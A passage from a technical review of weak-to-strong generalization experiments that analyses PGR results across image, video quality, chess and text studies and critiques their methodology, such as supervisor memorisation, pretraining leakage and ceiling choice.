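The CIFAR-100 students started from random weights, so they had no pretrained knowledge for the weak labels to elicit, but their PGRs with plain distillation still range from 48% to 84%. ViT-B, which had self-supervised pretraining on filling in pictures with most patches hidden, has PGRs of 62% and 53%. The datasets and gaps differ too much for this comparison to show that pretraining makes no difference. But the CIFAR-100 results show that a PGR of 70% or 80% is possible without eliciting pretrained knowledge.

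The gains probably arise in part because a better network design can learn a more accurate rule from the same imperfect labels. Averaging and the extra information in the supervisor's probabilities may also help. All three factors could contribute to the gains of pretrained students too.

This seems at first to conflict with *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls pretraining an essential prerequisite. The paper proves that, for a certain kind of hard task with many input dimensions, a strong model that starts from random weights learns almost nothing even from correct labels. Its ceiling is therefore below the supervisor's score, and PGR is invalid. In the paper's theoretical model, pretraining finds the direction in which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the right answer, training on weak labels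 can move the student closer still, until the supervisor's systematic errors prevent further progress.

The researchers also tested 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. One-billion-parameter models acted as supervisors, labelling which of two replies was more helpful or harmless. For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student failed to beat its supervisor. It improved with further pretraining, then levelled off. How well a linear probe could read the task from a checkpoint predicted the student's accuracy better than pretraining loss did.

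The two sets of results are compatible because the students learned in different ways. Yao and colleagues froze each checkpoint and trained only a linear layer on top, so a student with poor features could not improve them. Guo and colleagues trained every weight for 240 passes through the data, which was long enough for the network to learn its own features. Their networks also reach 75% to 80% accuracy when trained from scratch with correct labels, so CIFAR-100 is not a hard task in the sense of the proof. Yao and colleagues accept that gains can occur without pretraining in some settings and limit their claim to large language models.

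### Supervisors that label their own training images

The CIFAR-100 results are probably also inflated because the supervisor labels pictures whose correct answers it has already seen. Ordinary distillation uses the same training set for both networks, whereas in Burns and colleagues' language and AlexNet experiments, the supervisor labelled only examples it had not trained on.

Guo and colleagues follow an established distillation codebase for CIFAR-100, and their appendix describes no separate images for the supervisor to label. The supervisor, ShuffleNet-V1, therefore very probably labelled the same 50,000 images it had trained on.

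After hundreds of passes, a network has usually memorised many of its training labels. If the supervisor, ShuffleNet-V1, was right about 95% of its training pictures, the student would have learned from labels with 5% errors, rather than the 27.6% implied by the supervisor's test score of 72.40%. Much of the "recovered" gap would then come from ground-truth labels that the supervisor had memorised and passed on to the student. PGR does not reflect this because its weak score comes from the test set. Replacing that score with the 95% label accuracy would make the formula invalid, since 95% is above the ceiling.

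The ImageNet runs with ViT-B probably have the same problem to a lesser degree, because a network memorises less of a dataset 25 times as large. An experimenter could measure the effect by reporting the supervisor's accuracy on the pictures it labels, or avoid it by splitting the training set in two. Until somebody does, the CIFAR-100 PGRs are best read as upper estimates of what a student can recover from a supervisor that labels new pictures.

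### CLIP and the names of the categories

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Training on pictures from the web and their captions moves the features of each picture closer to those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a bicycle" and picking the closest. This is called zero-shot classification.

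In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CLIP as the strong student and ordinary image networks as the supervisors. Their main dataset was DomainNet, which shows 345 kinds of common object in six styles, and they treated each style as a separate task.

For each style, the supervisor trained on the dataset's training set and then labelled 80% of the test set, which it had not trained on. For clip art, that is about 11,700 pictures. The student trained on four fifths of these, or about 27 pictures per category, and the rest were used for tuning. The final scores apparently come from the remaining 20% of the test set, although the description of the procedure names the whole test set. If the scores did cover the whole set, most of the test pictures would also have been training pictures for the student and the ceiling model,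 and the ceiling of 74% on clip art seems too low for that.

Their method, class prototype learning, gives every category a list of numbers called a prototype. Each prototype starts as CLIP's text features for "a photo of a" followed by the category's name. The student compares a picture's features with all 345 prototypes and turns the similarities into probabilities. Training changes only the prototypes, to bring these probabilities closer to the supervisor's.

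With prototypes, the students averaged 64.74% across the six styles, 3.67 points more than the 61.07% average of the best competing method, a linear probe with plain distillation. The PGRs below follow from the published accuracies.

| Style | Supervisor | Distilled probe | Prototypes | Ceiling | PGR, probe | PGR, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.15% | 70.69% | 73.10% | 74.27% | 50% | 84% |
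| Infograph | 31.71% | 35.78% | 46.14% | 50.84% | 21% | 75% |
| Painting | 67.90% | 68.28% | 71.80% | 72.24% | 9% | 90% |
| Quickdraw | 46.70% | 48.15% | 47.96% | 49.92% | 45% | 39% |
| Real | 85.10% | 83.66% | 85.41% | 85.34% | −600% | 129% |
| Sketch | 52.26% | 59.88% | 64.01% | 66.64% | 53% | 82% |

The extreme values for "Real", the photographs, are meaningless because the gap is only 0.24 points. The other five styles have gaps large enough to use, and prototypes close 75% to 90% of the gap on four of them.

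Pretraining leakage is a much greater concern with CLIP than with DINO. A caption such as "my dog on the beach" is almost a label, so CLIP was pretrained on human answers to this kind of question. Class prototype learning uses them directly, because the student starts as CLIP's zero-shot classifier before it is trained on any weak labels. Li and colleagues don't report the zero-shot accuracies, so it is unclear how much the weak labels added.

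Their other results suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the starting point. They note that CLIP's zero-shot ability is lower on Quickdraw, a collection of players' quick doodles. Quickdraw is also the only style on which prototypes did no better than the distilled probe, which does not start from the category names.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with five supervisors on clip art. The supervisors' accuracies ranged from 51.33% to 69.47%, but this made almost no difference to the students, which all scored between 71.84% and 72.47%. PGR was 90% with the worst supervisor and 63% with the best, because a bad supervisor widens the gap that CLIP then closes. The distilled probes depended more on their supervisors, with scores from 65.89% to 71.53%.

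If CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on clip art were 70%, PGR with the worst supervisor would be 81% before any training, and training on the weak labels would raise it by only 8 percentage points. With 70% as the baseline instead of the supervisor's score, the student would have closed 45% of the gap to the ceiling. The real figures could be higher or lower, but an experimenter can measure the zero-shot score without training.

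The probes also show that the original confidence loss can be unreliable with many categories. On infographics, a probe trained with it scored 18.37%, 13 points below its supervisor. A newly initialised probe has no good predictions for the loss to reinforce. The adaptive loss reached 33.78%, though plain distillation did slightly better.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles. On the clip art images, the student scored 66.98% and the ceiling model 65.34%. The student may have scored higher because the weak labels moved it less far from CLIP's original text features than the correct labels moved the ceiling model, which may have overfitted a small training set. If so, the student's lead would again come from CLIP's captions rather than from the supervisor.

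### Several specialised supervisors

The supervisor's accuracy matters much more when the student has not learned from captions. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) trained AlexNet's classification layer for different lengths of time and used each version to supervise a DINO transformer. PGR was high when the supervisor's score was close to the ceiling of 74% and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse, which is the opposite of the pattern with CLIP.

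Their remedy was to replace one general supervisor with several specialists. They weakened AlexNet deliberately, by training its classification layer for a single pass, and used DINOv2 as the student. At successive levels, two, four and eight specialists divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories between them, so that each of the eight covered 125. Training at each level has three steps:

1. For every picture, the method picks the specialist whose prediction is closest to the student's current one.
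2. It discards labels that disagree too strongly with the student's predictions, using agreement among the top three categories as the test.
3. The student trains on the remaining labels, and its new predictions guide the choice of specialists at the next level.

When ground truth was used to select which specialist labelled each picture, each doubling of the number of specialists raised their combined accuracy by more than 5 points. About two thirds of this improvement remained when the student selected the specialist instead. The student's PGR was more than 15% higher than with a single supervisor. In a similar experiment on DomainNet, with a specialist for each of the six styles, PGR improved by 17% when the students learned only from the supervisors' top answers and by 14% when they learned from the full probabilities, so the benefit doesn't depend on the additional information in the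 probabilities.

Part of the specialists' advantage comes from having an easier task. A network choosing among 125 categories will be right more often than one choosing among 1,000, provided the correct category is on its list. The student meets that condition by picking a specialist whose list includes the correct category. The labels then combine the student's coarse classification with the specialist's finer one, so they are no longer purely weak supervision.

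It also becomes unclear which weak score PGR should use. Suppose the general supervisor scores 40%, its student 56% and the ceiling model 80%, giving a PGR of 40%. If the specialists together score 50% and their student 62%, PGR is 55% measured from the general supervisor but still 40% measured from the specialists. The higher figure fairly describes the benefit of reorganising the supervisors, but it doesn't mean that the student generalises further beyond the labels it receives.

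The general supervisor is like one person, and the specialists are like a panel of experts. A panel would help on questions that at least one expert can answer, but Liu and Alahi expect some questions to be beyond all the supervisors combined. Their filter is meant for those questions, and it depends on the student already being more accurate on them than the supervisors.

### Segmentation, detection and video quality

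Few studies outside classification provide all three scores that PGR requires. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) covers segmentation of brain images, in which a model outlines each cell nucleus. The student beat its supervisor on 100 image tiles with ground truth. Calculating PGR would also require a ceiling model trained on correct outlines, but outlining thousands of overlapping nuclei by hand is the work that automatic training is meant to avoid. For object detection, *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* reports that a weaker network's guidance made training on the COCO photographs 1.7 times faster, which measures speed, not the recovered gap.

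A study of video quality does include a ceiling. In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision-Chat-7B, an image–text model, to predict how good a video looks to viewers. The supervisors were five existing quality models trained on human ratings from the LSVQ dataset. Each labelled 27,000 new social media videos to train a separate student. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model ranks the videos in the same order as the viewers did.

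On familiar kinds of video, the best supervisor scored 0.849, its student 0.845 and the ceiling model 0.851, a PGR of −200%. On unfamiliar kinds, such as video game recordings and heavily compressed clips, the same supervisor scored 0.574, its student 0.582 and the ceiling model 0.577, a PGR of 267%. Within each group, the scores differ by at most 0.008. FAST-VQA, a weaker supervisor on unfamiliar videos, left a gap to the ceiling wide enough to interpret. It scored 0.486 and its student 0.543, a PGR of 63%.

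Cao and colleagues then combined the five supervisors and added pairs of videos that they had blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged to known degrees. After three rounds of training, the student reached 0.865 on familiar videos, above the ceiling of 0.851. But the labels on the damaged pairs are nearly all correct, because the more heavily compressed copy of a video almost always looks worse. The final student therefore had better information than its weak supervisors could provide.

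Even the simpler comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the ceiling model trained on LSVQ videos while the students trained on a new collection chosen for its variety. A student that beats the ceiling on unfamiliar videos may do so because of its training videos rather than its labels. Testing this would require collecting human ratings for the new videos and training the ceiling model on that collection.

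## Image studies where the supervisor was trained on different data

When AlexNet supervised DINO, it labelled the same kind of photographs it had trained on. People who supervise a more capable model will often have to judge material they don't know well. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it handles later.

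A shift can lower PGR in two ways. It makes the weak labels worse, which can reduce what the student learns. It also lowers the supervisor's score, while the ceiling model trains on correct labels for the new material, so the gap between them widens. PGR can therefore drop even if the student gains as much accuracy as before.

### Damaged photographs

Jeon and colleagues first used ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with photographs damaged by blur, noise, JPEG compression and other means. AlexNet, which had trained only on undamaged photographs, labelled the damaged ones, and DINO's ResNet-50 learned from these labels. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of damage.

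The count of 11 comes from averaging the PGRs of two set-ups. PGR was negative for 6 types of damage with the ready-made AlexNet, and for 14 with copies of AlexNet whose output layer the team had retrained. For 3 of the 11 types, the average was between 0 and −0.5%, so those students roughly matched their supervisors. The worst average was about −8%, for a distortion that resembles looking through frosted glass.

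The table shows some of the results with the ready-made AlexNet. The gains follow from the published PGRs and accuracies.

| Damage | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student's gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.0% | 5.7 points | 74% |
| Changed saturation | 45.7% | 59.7% | 6.2 points | 44% |
| Changed brightness | 42.7% | 58.6% | 6.3 points | 40% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 1.5 points | 10% |
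| Changed contrast | 9.2% | 52.0% | 1.1 points | 3% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 40.1% | −0.4 points | −1% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −1.8 points | −9% |

With changed brightness, PGR is little more than half its value on undamaged pictures, although the student's gain over AlexNet is slightly larger. PGR falls only because the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling model doubles, as AlexNet loses 13.6 points of accuracy and the ceiling model loses 5.4. With JPEG compression, the student's gain shrinks, and with noise it disappears.

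The lack of any gain suggests that AlexNet's mistakes follow a pattern, for instance because noise makes many different objects look like the same few categories. The number of wrong labels cannot fully explain these failures. AlexNet is right on only 5% of the noisy pictures, but if its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 999 categories, the right label would still be about 50 times as common as any particular wrong one, and a student with enough pictures could learn it.

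### New cameras, hospitals and years

Jeon and colleagues then tested three datasets in which the shift arose naturally. The first has images of wild animals from automatic cameras, and the new images come from cameras in other places. The second has microscope images of tissue that may contain a tumour, and the new images come from a different hospital. The third has satellite images from different periods. AlexNet was trained on the old images and then labelled the new ones to train DINO's ViT-B/8. The table gives averages over ten runs for naive training and for RAVEN, the team's method for combining several supervisors.

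| | Wildlife cameras | Tumour slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.83% | 66.90% | 26.18% |
| Naive student | 46.82% | 67.83% | 25.68% |
| RAVEN, 3 supervisors | 52.79% | 73.67% | 29.46% |
| Ceiling | 94.76% | 97.93% | 59.72% |
| PGR, naive | 4.21% | 2.47% | −1.26% |
| PGR, RAVEN | 16.25% | 21.95% | 10.06% |

The naive students' average PGR is 1.80%, compared with 61% for the same two networks on ordinary ImageNet images. These results differ in task as well as in distribution shift, so the ImageNet-C results are the cleaner comparison, but all three naive students improved very little on their supervisors.

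The supervisors' accuracies also varied much more on unfamiliar pictures. On familiar pictures, the AlexNet copies for each dataset were all within about two points of the same accuracy. On pictures from the new wildlife cameras, their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, although the copies differed mainly in the random numbers used to start training. A test on familiar pictures would not have shown which copies would be accurate on the new cameras.

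### How RAVEN chooses between supervisors

RAVEN tries to find the better supervisors without any correct labels for the new pictures. The training has four steps:

1. Three copies of AlexNet, trained from different random starting points, each label all the new pictures.
2. The method picks out the easy pictures, on which all three choose the same category. The student trains on these first, using the average of the three labels.
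3. The student then trains on all the pictures. The target for each one is a weighted average of the three labels, with equal weights at the start.
4. After each small batch, the method shifts some weight towards the supervisors whose labels best fit the student's current predictions. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and returns to step 3.

Both the student and the weights $\theta_i$ are adjusted to reduce the same loss:

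$$L = \text{CE}\Big(f(x),\ \sum_i \theta_i f_{w_i}(x)\Big) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \text{CE}\big(f(x), f_{w_i}(x)\big)$$

Here $f_{w_i}(x)$ is the label from supervisor $i$. Suppose the student gives a picture a 70% chance of showing a deer and a 20% chance of showing a cow. A supervisor certain of "deer" has a cross-entropy of 0.36, and one certain of "cow" has 1.61, so moving weight to the first supervisor lowers the loss. Over thousands of pictures, the weight concentrates on the supervisor that agrees most with the student.

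Agreement with the student is useful only if the student's predictions are already roughly right. The easy pictures are meant to ensure this. Without them, the method could give the most weight to whichever supervisor happened to resemble an untrained classifier. Jeon and colleagues' theoretical explanation also assumes that the supervisors' combined predictions resemble those of the best one. If most of the supervisors made the same mistake and the best one did not, the method could favour the wrong supervisors. In practice, the best supervisor usually ended up with the most weight. On the wildlife and tumour pictures, the exceptions were the runs where the supervisors differed most in accuracy, and where the choice between them therefore mattered most.

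RAVEN's average PGR with three supervisors was 16.09%. Averaging the three labels gave 10.39%, so much of the improvement over naive training came from having three supervisors. Starting with the easy pictures added almost nothing by itself, while the learned weights alone raised PGR to 14.28%. The researchers also used ground truth to pick the best of the three supervisors and trained a student on its labels alone. That student's average PGR was 15.00%, so RAVEN did about as well as using ground truth to choose the supervisor.

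Some of the 16% may not come from the student generalising. For methods with several supervisors, the weak score in PGR is the average accuracy of the individual supervisors. Three combined supervisors are often more accurate than the average one, and a student that only copied their combined answers would then have a positive PGR. Comparing the student's accuracy with that of the weighted labels would separate the gain from combining supervisors from the student's own generalisation.

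Jeon and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that human supervisors differ in more than their starting points. They also tried supervisors trained on pictures from different cameras, hospitals or periods. With these supervisors, RAVEN's average PGR was 10.49%, while that of naive training fell to −2.08%. On the wildlife pictures, the naive student scored 48.41%, below its supervisors' 53.80%.

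### What the ceiling includes

For each dataset, Jeon and colleagues split the new pictures at random, using 70% to train the student and the ceiling model, 10% for tuning and 20% for the test. The ceiling model was therefore trained on correctly labelled pictures from the same cameras as the test pictures, whereas AlexNet had not been trained on any pictures from those cameras. Automatic cameras often take several shots of one animal, so a random split may also put nearly identical pictures in the training and test sets.

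The 50.9-point gap on the wildlife pictures therefore reflects both AlexNet's limited ability and its lack of training on pictures from the new cameras. The equivalent for the radiologist would be a comparison with a better doctor who had also spent months studying correctly diagnosed scans from the new machine. That comparison would not show how much of the difference between the two doctors was due to ability.

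The way *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* split the shortfall of its reward models could help to separate such effects. Unlike RAVEN's students, those models met data from the new source only in the test. In symbols, the split is

$$\underbrace{C_{\text{new}} - S}_{\text{shortfall}} = \underbrace{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}_{\text{transfer}} + \underbrace{C_{\text{old}} - S}_{\text{weak labels}}$$

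$S$ is the student's score, and $C_{\text{new}}$ and $C_{\text{old}}$ are the scores of strong models trained on correct labels from the new and old sources, respectively. All three scores come from the same test on new data. The transfer loss is the same for every student because it does not involve weak labels.

| Average loss in points | Total | Transfer | Weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
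| Confidence loss | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer and the weak model makes the final choice. ANCHOR, the paper's own method, penalises the student when its internal features drift from those it had after pretraining. It removes 80% of the loss from weak labels but only 14% of the total shortfall, so reporting only the total would make ANCHOR look like a minor improvement.

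The choice of ceiling affects some individual results even more. In one case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The models were tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the typical answer is much shorter. The supervisor scored 52.96%, the naive student 54.42% and the ANCHOR student 61.15%. A strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 60.98%, and one trained on correct labels from Anthropic's data scored 72.64%. If the ceiling is the model trained on Anthropic's data, PGR is 7% for the naive student and 42% for ANCHOR. If the ceiling is the HelpSteer3 model, PGR is 18% for the naive student and 102% for ANCHOR.

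Two additional runs would allow a similar analysis of the image results. The first would train DINO on correct labels from the old wildlife cameras and test it on the new ones. If it scored 70%, then 24.76 points of the naive student's 47.94-point shortfall would come from transfer and 23.18 from weak labels. The run would also provide the baseline for the outperforming ratio that Dong and colleagues proposed. If DINO scored above RAVEN's 52.79%, training the strong model directly on labels for the old cameras would be the better choice for anyone who had them.

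This first run is not enough, because RAVEN's students trained on pictures from the new cameras, even though many of the labels were wrong. They could therefore do better than a DINO model trained on pictures from the old cameras, which would make the loss from weak labels negative. The second run would train AlexNet on correct labels for half of the new pictures, then use it to label the other half for a student. This supervisor would still have limited ability, but it would have trained on pictures from the new cameras. Its student's lead over a student of the original AlexNet would measure the loss from training the supervisor on different data. The remaining distance from the ceiling would measure the loss from AlexNet's limited ability. Both students and the ceiling model would have to train on the same half of the new pictures. The datasets already include the necessary labels.

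### Equal gains with very different PGRs

Jeon and colleagues also tested RAVEN on text, which allows a comparison between images and text within one study. One task was to predict the ratings of Amazon reviews written by people whose reviews the supervisor had not seen. The supervisor and student were again Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters respectively.

| | Student's gain | Gap | PGR |
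|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, naive | 0.43 points | 3.98 points | 10.88% |
| Wildlife cameras, naive | 2.99 points | 50.93 points | 4.21% |
| Amazon reviews, RAVEN | 2.97 points | 3.98 points | 74.56% |
| Wildlife cameras, RAVEN | 8.96 points | 50.93 points | 16.25% |

With naive training, the image student gained seven times as much accuracy as the text student but had less than half the PGR. The contrast is larger in the second and third rows, where a gain of about 3 points is 4% of the gap on wildlife pictures and 75% of the gap on reviews. The ceiling on reviews is only 72.15%, so there was little room for any student to improve. These PGRs are not evidence that weak supervision works better on text than on images.

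The gap also distorts comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar text. The naive Llama student gained 0.49 points with a PGR of 31% on reviews by familiar people, and 0.43 points with a PGR of 11% on reviews by new people. PGR can fall when the gain grows. When a small Qwen model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one, the gain rose from 0.90 points on familiar people's reviews to 1.35 on new people's, while PGR fell from 53% to 30%. The students had more training examples in the unfamiliar setting, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the shift.

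A test on medical exam questions is an extreme case. The supervisor learned from Indian exams, then labelled questions from American exams to train Meditron-7B, a medical language model. The supervisor scored 25.7%, the naive student 26.0% and the ceiling model 27.6%. The published PGR is 17.9%, more than four times the figure for wildlife cameras, although the student answered only three more questions per thousand correctly than the supervisor.

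The PGR of 4.21% for wildlife cameras is also lower than the 5.9% implied by the average accuracies (2.99/50.93). This is because, according to the paper's appendix, the published figure is the average of PGRs calculated separately for each run from that run's own supervisor and ceiling model. When a run has several supervisors, the calculation first averages their accuracies and their gaps to the matching ceiling models.

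Suppose the ceiling is 95% and there are two runs. In the first, a supervisor with 35% accuracy trains a student that reaches 45%, so PGR is 10/60, or 17%. In the second, a supervisor with 55% accuracy trains a student that reaches 49%, so PGR is −6/40, or −15%. Dividing before averaging gives a PGR of about 1%, while averaging first gives a gain of 2 points over a gap of 50, or 4%. The loss counts for more in the average PGR because the better supervisor leaves a smaller gap. The same effect probably occurred with the wildlife cameras, where the naive students' accuracies varied much less than their supervisors' did. It is too small to explain RAVEN's advantage, but it is large relative to a PGR of 4%.

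Reporting PGR gains as percentages also causes confusion. The paper describes RAVEN as a 55% improvement over plain averaging on images, which is the relative rise in PGR from 10.39% to 16.09%. Accuracy improves by 2.2 points.

### Misleading backgrounds

The supervisor's data can also contain the same kinds of pictures as the student's, but in different proportions. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on most of the training data but doesn't determine the right answer. It fails on the minority of pictures with an unusual background, such as a cow in a desert.

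Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, extended the variance theory of Dong and colleagues to this problem. In their model of regression, both networks could represent the right answer perfectly, so the errors come from noise in the supervisor's labelled data. The stronger network needs fewer dimensions to represent the background. If the two networks represent backgrounds in completely different ways and the student has plenty of weak labels, the errors are approximately

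$$\text{Error}(\text{supervisor}) = v\left(p + (t-\ell)^2 s\right)$$

$$\text{Error}(\text{student}) = v\left(1 + (u-\ell)^2 s\right)$$

The share of minority pictures is $\ell$ in the supervisor's training data, $u$ in the student's and $t$ in the test data. The number $p \ge 2$ reflects how many dimensions the supervisor uses for the background. The separation $s$ measures how different the two groups of pictures are in the supervisor's representation, and $v$ depends on the label noise and the amount of labelled data.

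The student's error is lowest when $u$ equals $\ell$, so that its pictures have the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's. The supervisor's predictions are most reliable, on average, at the mix it trained on, just as a line fitted to a set of points is most reliable near their average. A student that does not share the supervisor's way of representing backgrounds learns the supervisor's average prediction for the mix in the student's own pictures. If that mix differs from the supervisor's, the student learns a larger error, and more weak labels do not remove it.

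Suppose 40% of the supervisor's training pictures are from the minority and the test is balanced, with $p=3$ and $s=40$. The supervisor's error is then 3.4 in units of $v$. The student's error is 1.0 if 40% of its pictures are also from the minority, but 4.6, worse than the supervisor's, if 10% are. If the ceiling model's error is close to zero, PGR would be about 71% in the first case and −35% in the second, even though the models and the test are the same in both.

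Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets:

- Waterbirds, where the type of bird usually matches the background.
- BFFHQ, a set of faces in which age and gender are correlated.
- ImageNet-9, where objects usually appear against typical backgrounds.
- BG-COCO, their own collection of cats and dogs placed in indoor and outdoor scenes.

The experiments paired five pretrained networks in all ten combinations and trained only a classifier on the frozen features. For each dataset, they kept only the pairs in which the same network was stronger throughout. The roles within a pair could vary by dataset. For example, CLIP supervised DINOv2 on Waterbirds, but the roles were reversed on the face dataset.

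When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own images became more balanced. When the supervisor was trained on the original, unbalanced data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets if the student's images were equally unbalanced, but it shrank as they became more balanced. This decline is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for spurious correlations when the labels are correct, though here the labels came from a weak supervisor.

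Their remedy is to train the student a second time. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, the method keeps only the pictures on which the student is most confident and retrains it on their weak labels with a gentler loss, called generalised cross-entropy:

$$L = \frac{1-p_w^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p_w$ is the student's probability for the supervisor's chosen category, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives that category only a 1% chance, ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6, while this loss is 1.4 at $q=0.7$, so a wrong label that the student confidently rejects has less influence. The method works without marking which pictures belong to the minority.

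Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean improvement over naive training was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. For the group on which the model did worst, the mean improvement was 21.1% on Waterbirds, 3.8% on BFFHQ and 7.7% on BG-COCO. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group. These are percentages of the naive student's accuracy, so a rise from 80% to 85.6% would count as 7%. In the three comparisons without a gain, the supervisor's data were unbalanced, the student's were balanced, and the pair of models included MAE, a network pretrained to fill in missing parts of pictures.

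In that setting, selecting high-confidence pictures mattered most. Retraining on all the pictures instead lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, whereas going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point. The selection tends to remove minority pictures, which brings the student's mix of pictures closer to the supervisor's. This agrees with the theory, but it means the method works partly by discarding the pictures that would normally help a model ignore the background.

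Liu and colleagues report gains over the supervisor instead of PGR, so they avoid a difficult choice of ceiling. In the original Waterbirds training set, only 5% of the pictures belong to the minority. A strong model trained on correct labels for this set might itself rely on the background, and would then score lower on a balanced test than one trained on balanced pictures. Either model could serve as the ceiling, and the same student would have a different PGR with each. The mix of test pictures can also change the sign of PGR. If a student gained 6 points on the majority and lost 20 on the minority, its accuracy would rise by 4.7 points on a test with 5% minority pictures and fall by 7 points on a balanced one. PGR would then be positive on the first test and negative on the second, if the ceiling was above the supervisor's score on both.

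## Evidence from chess, molecules and other data

Burns and colleagues also tested models on chess puzzles, which involve neither pictures nor ordinary sentences. The puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. Each consists of a position and the best sequence of moves from it, and the models had to give the first move.

All the models were language models from the GPT-4 family, so they received each position as text. The prompt listed every move leading to it, and the model continued with a move such as "Qf5". The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and labelled another 50,000 for the student. The test had 5,000 puzzles.

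A typical chess position allows a few dozen legal moves, so a supervisor can score far below the 50% that guessing achieves on a yes-or-no task, which leaves room for a much larger gap. The labels also contain less information than those in the language tasks, because the student is trained only on the supervisor's most likely move, without the probabilities of the others.

### Larger students recover less

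On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose with supervisor size and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger, whereas on the language tasks it rose.

Part of this decline could come from larger students' higher ceilings. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and a medium-sized and a large student both solve 28%. If their ceilings are 40% and 70%, their PGRs are 40% and 16%, even though they solve the same share of puzzles. The ceiling may not be the whole explanation. Under the smallest supervisors, accuracy hardly changed with student size, and Burns and colleagues saw signs that under some supervisors the largest students did worse than smaller ones.

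They also measured how well each model solved the puzzles before finetuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up below this baseline, so training on the weak labels had made them worse. PGR can still be positive in such cases. If the large model in the example had solved 35% of the puzzles before finetuning, training on the weak labels would have lowered its accuracy by 7 percentage points, but its PGR would still be 16%.

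The models do well without finetuning because their pretraining data included chess games in the same notation as the prompts. OpenAI kept only games between players rated at least 1800 Elo, roughly the level of a strong club player. The games record the moves people played, not the best moves, so the puzzle answers did not leak directly. But the models had seen a large amount of good human play in the same format as the finetuning data.

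Chess is only partly evidence about data other than language. The answers depend on calculation rather than on the meaning of words, and the opposite trend in PGR shows that results from the language tasks do not carry over to every task, even with the same family of models. But the experiment still uses language models, with text input and language-model pretraining, so it can't show how a network pretrained differently would behave. It also has its own form of pretraining leakage.

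### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Small gaps gave much better results than large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping across the large gaps. They used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

A made-up example shows why this could help. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three successively larger models have ceilings of 35%, 50% and 65%. A student that recovers 10% of the gap in one jump reaches 24.5%. If each of three smaller steps recovers 40% of the gap between the current supervisor and the next ceiling, the scores are 26%, 35.6% and 47.4%, and the final PGR is 61%. The example is optimistic because each intermediate model passes on some of the errors it learned from the previous one.

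In the chess experiment, bootstrapping raised performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas with naive training it levelled off. The final student was trained on no more puzzles than a naive student, but the whole procedure used 150,000 weakly labelled puzzles instead of 50,000. A naive student trained on all 150,000 would be a useful control.

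Bootstrapping helped mainly in chess. In preliminary tests, it helped slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues expected this because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between the models widened, so there was little for smaller steps to improve. Bootstrapping lowered PGR in Jeon and colleagues' image experiment. There, the intermediate network labelled pictures it had just trained on, whereas the chess models always labelled new puzzles.

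### Training on easy puzzles

A human supervisor's labels will probably be reliable on easy questions and poor on hard ones. Burns and colleagues isolated one part of this problem by giving models correct labels for easy chess puzzles only. Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle, and rates both on the same Elo scale. The team finetuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard.

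Across the whole test set, these models did well and beat the untrained models, even with a cutoff of 800. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well beyond the training range, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse.

The labels were all correct, so label errors can't have caused this failure. But the ratings are imperfect. They measure how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models only had to find the first, and some puzzles that people find easy may be hard for a model.

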